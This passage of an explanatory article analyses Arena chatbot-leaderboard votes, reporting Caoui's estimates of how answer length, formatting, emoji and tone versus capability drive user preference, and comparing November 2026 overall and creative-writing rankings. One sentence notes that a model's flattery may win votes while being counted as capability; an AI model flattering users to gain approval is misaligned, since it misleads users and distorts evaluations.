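| Difference between two answers | Coefficient | Worth in points | Spread of tastes |
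|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores 10 points higher on a 100-point benchmark index | 0.341 | 59 | 0.075 |
| Longer by one standard deviation (about 1,200 tokens) | 0.694 | 121 | 1.098 |
| More bold by one standard deviation | 0.103 | 18 | 0.680 |
| Contains a table | 0.207 | 36 | 0.852 |
| Contains emoji | 0.093 | 16 | 1.176 |
| Tentative wording instead of neutral | −0.215 | −37 | 0.256 |
| Negative tone instead of neutral | −0.337 | −59 | 0.424 |

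Voters largely agree that a more capable model is better, but they differ widely over presentation. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Caoui assumes, about 26% of voters would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, and 47% would prefer the one without emoji. Strong likes and dislikes for emoji can therefore average out to a small effect.

The spread of tastes is hard to estimate because the data contain only about 1.5 battles per user or session. The length coefficient also depends heavily on the assumptions, and was only 0.086 when Caoui assumed that every voter had the same tastes on every prompt.

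Models with higher scores on knowledge tests did better on all kinds of prompts. Higher coding scores helped with coding and mathematics, but among models with similar knowledge scores, they tended to go with lower utility in casual conversation and many writing tasks. Voters therefore reward the abilities that suit the question, so a single benchmark can be a poor standard for judging votes.

Caoui then estimated how much better off users were with the models available in July 2025 than with those of July 2024. He simulated the 2025 models as they were, then again with the same capabilities but the average style of the 2024 models on each topic. The average benefit to users, in units of utility, was 4.60 in 2024 and 6.35 in 2025, but only 5.66 when the 2025 models wrote in the 2024 style. If people pick the best model for each prompt, capability therefore accounts for about 61% of the gain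 and style for 39%. If they stay with one company, capability's share is 58%.

| Kind of request | Capability's share, best model for each prompt | Capability's share, one company |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 68% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 66% |
| Writing | 65% | 62% |
| Information | 60% | 57% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 54% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 53% |
| All requests | 61% | 58% |

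These are shares of one year's improvement, so they don't mean that style decides 39% of votes or explains 39% of the difference between two models' scores. Caoui also adjusted the mix of topics to match ChatGPT use, which involves less coding and mathematics than Arena does.

The line between capability and style is also partly a choice. Caoui's main analysis counts length as style, but he acknowledges that the length coefficient probably also reflects more complete and accurate answers, which would make capability's share too low. An unmeasured habit such as flattery makes that share too high, because its appeal becomes part of ξ and appears to be counted as capability.

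### Arena's ranking in November 2026

On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places in Arena's text ranking. This is very probably the adjusted ranking, since style control is the default for text. A complaint on the page for Arena's public dataset, *Text style control is out of sync*, supports this reading. The user andreferretti noted that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the dataset, and Arena's staff then updated the dataset. The November 22 page doesn't show raw positions, so readers can't tell from it which of the leaders style control had helped.

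The type of prompt changes the order considerably. The next table compares the overall ranking with Arena's ranking for creative writing on the same day.

| Model | Overall rank | Overall score | Creative writing rank | Creative writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 | 4 | 1,518 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 2 | 1,521 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1,512 | 5 | 1,504 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,507 | 3 | 1,518 |
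| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1,502 | 1 | 1,525 |

Claude Fable 5.2 was 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon overall but 7 points ahead on creative writing. This 32-point swing is nearly as large as the gap between first and fifteenth place overall.

No OpenAI model was in the overall top 15, although Arena had added GPT-6 Astra to the text ranking in September. Blaming this on voters' tastes because of a high opinion of OpenAI's models would repeat the mistake of judging Compar:IA's ranking by where it put GPT-5.3.

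Arena also has an Expert ranking, based on expert-level prompts. Presentation should matter less on harder prompts, because the answers differ more in substance. Chiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4 Turbo judged answers from an older GPT-4 model and Llama 2 70B. The older GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. These figures come from only 30 prompts per topic and an AI judge with its own biases. Today's best models may also differ less on hard questions than those two did.

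Style control still changed the rankings on hard prompts in summer 2024, lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third (LMSYS, 2024). Voters who write expert prompts may also lack the expertise to judge the answers, since even specialists ask about things they don't know.
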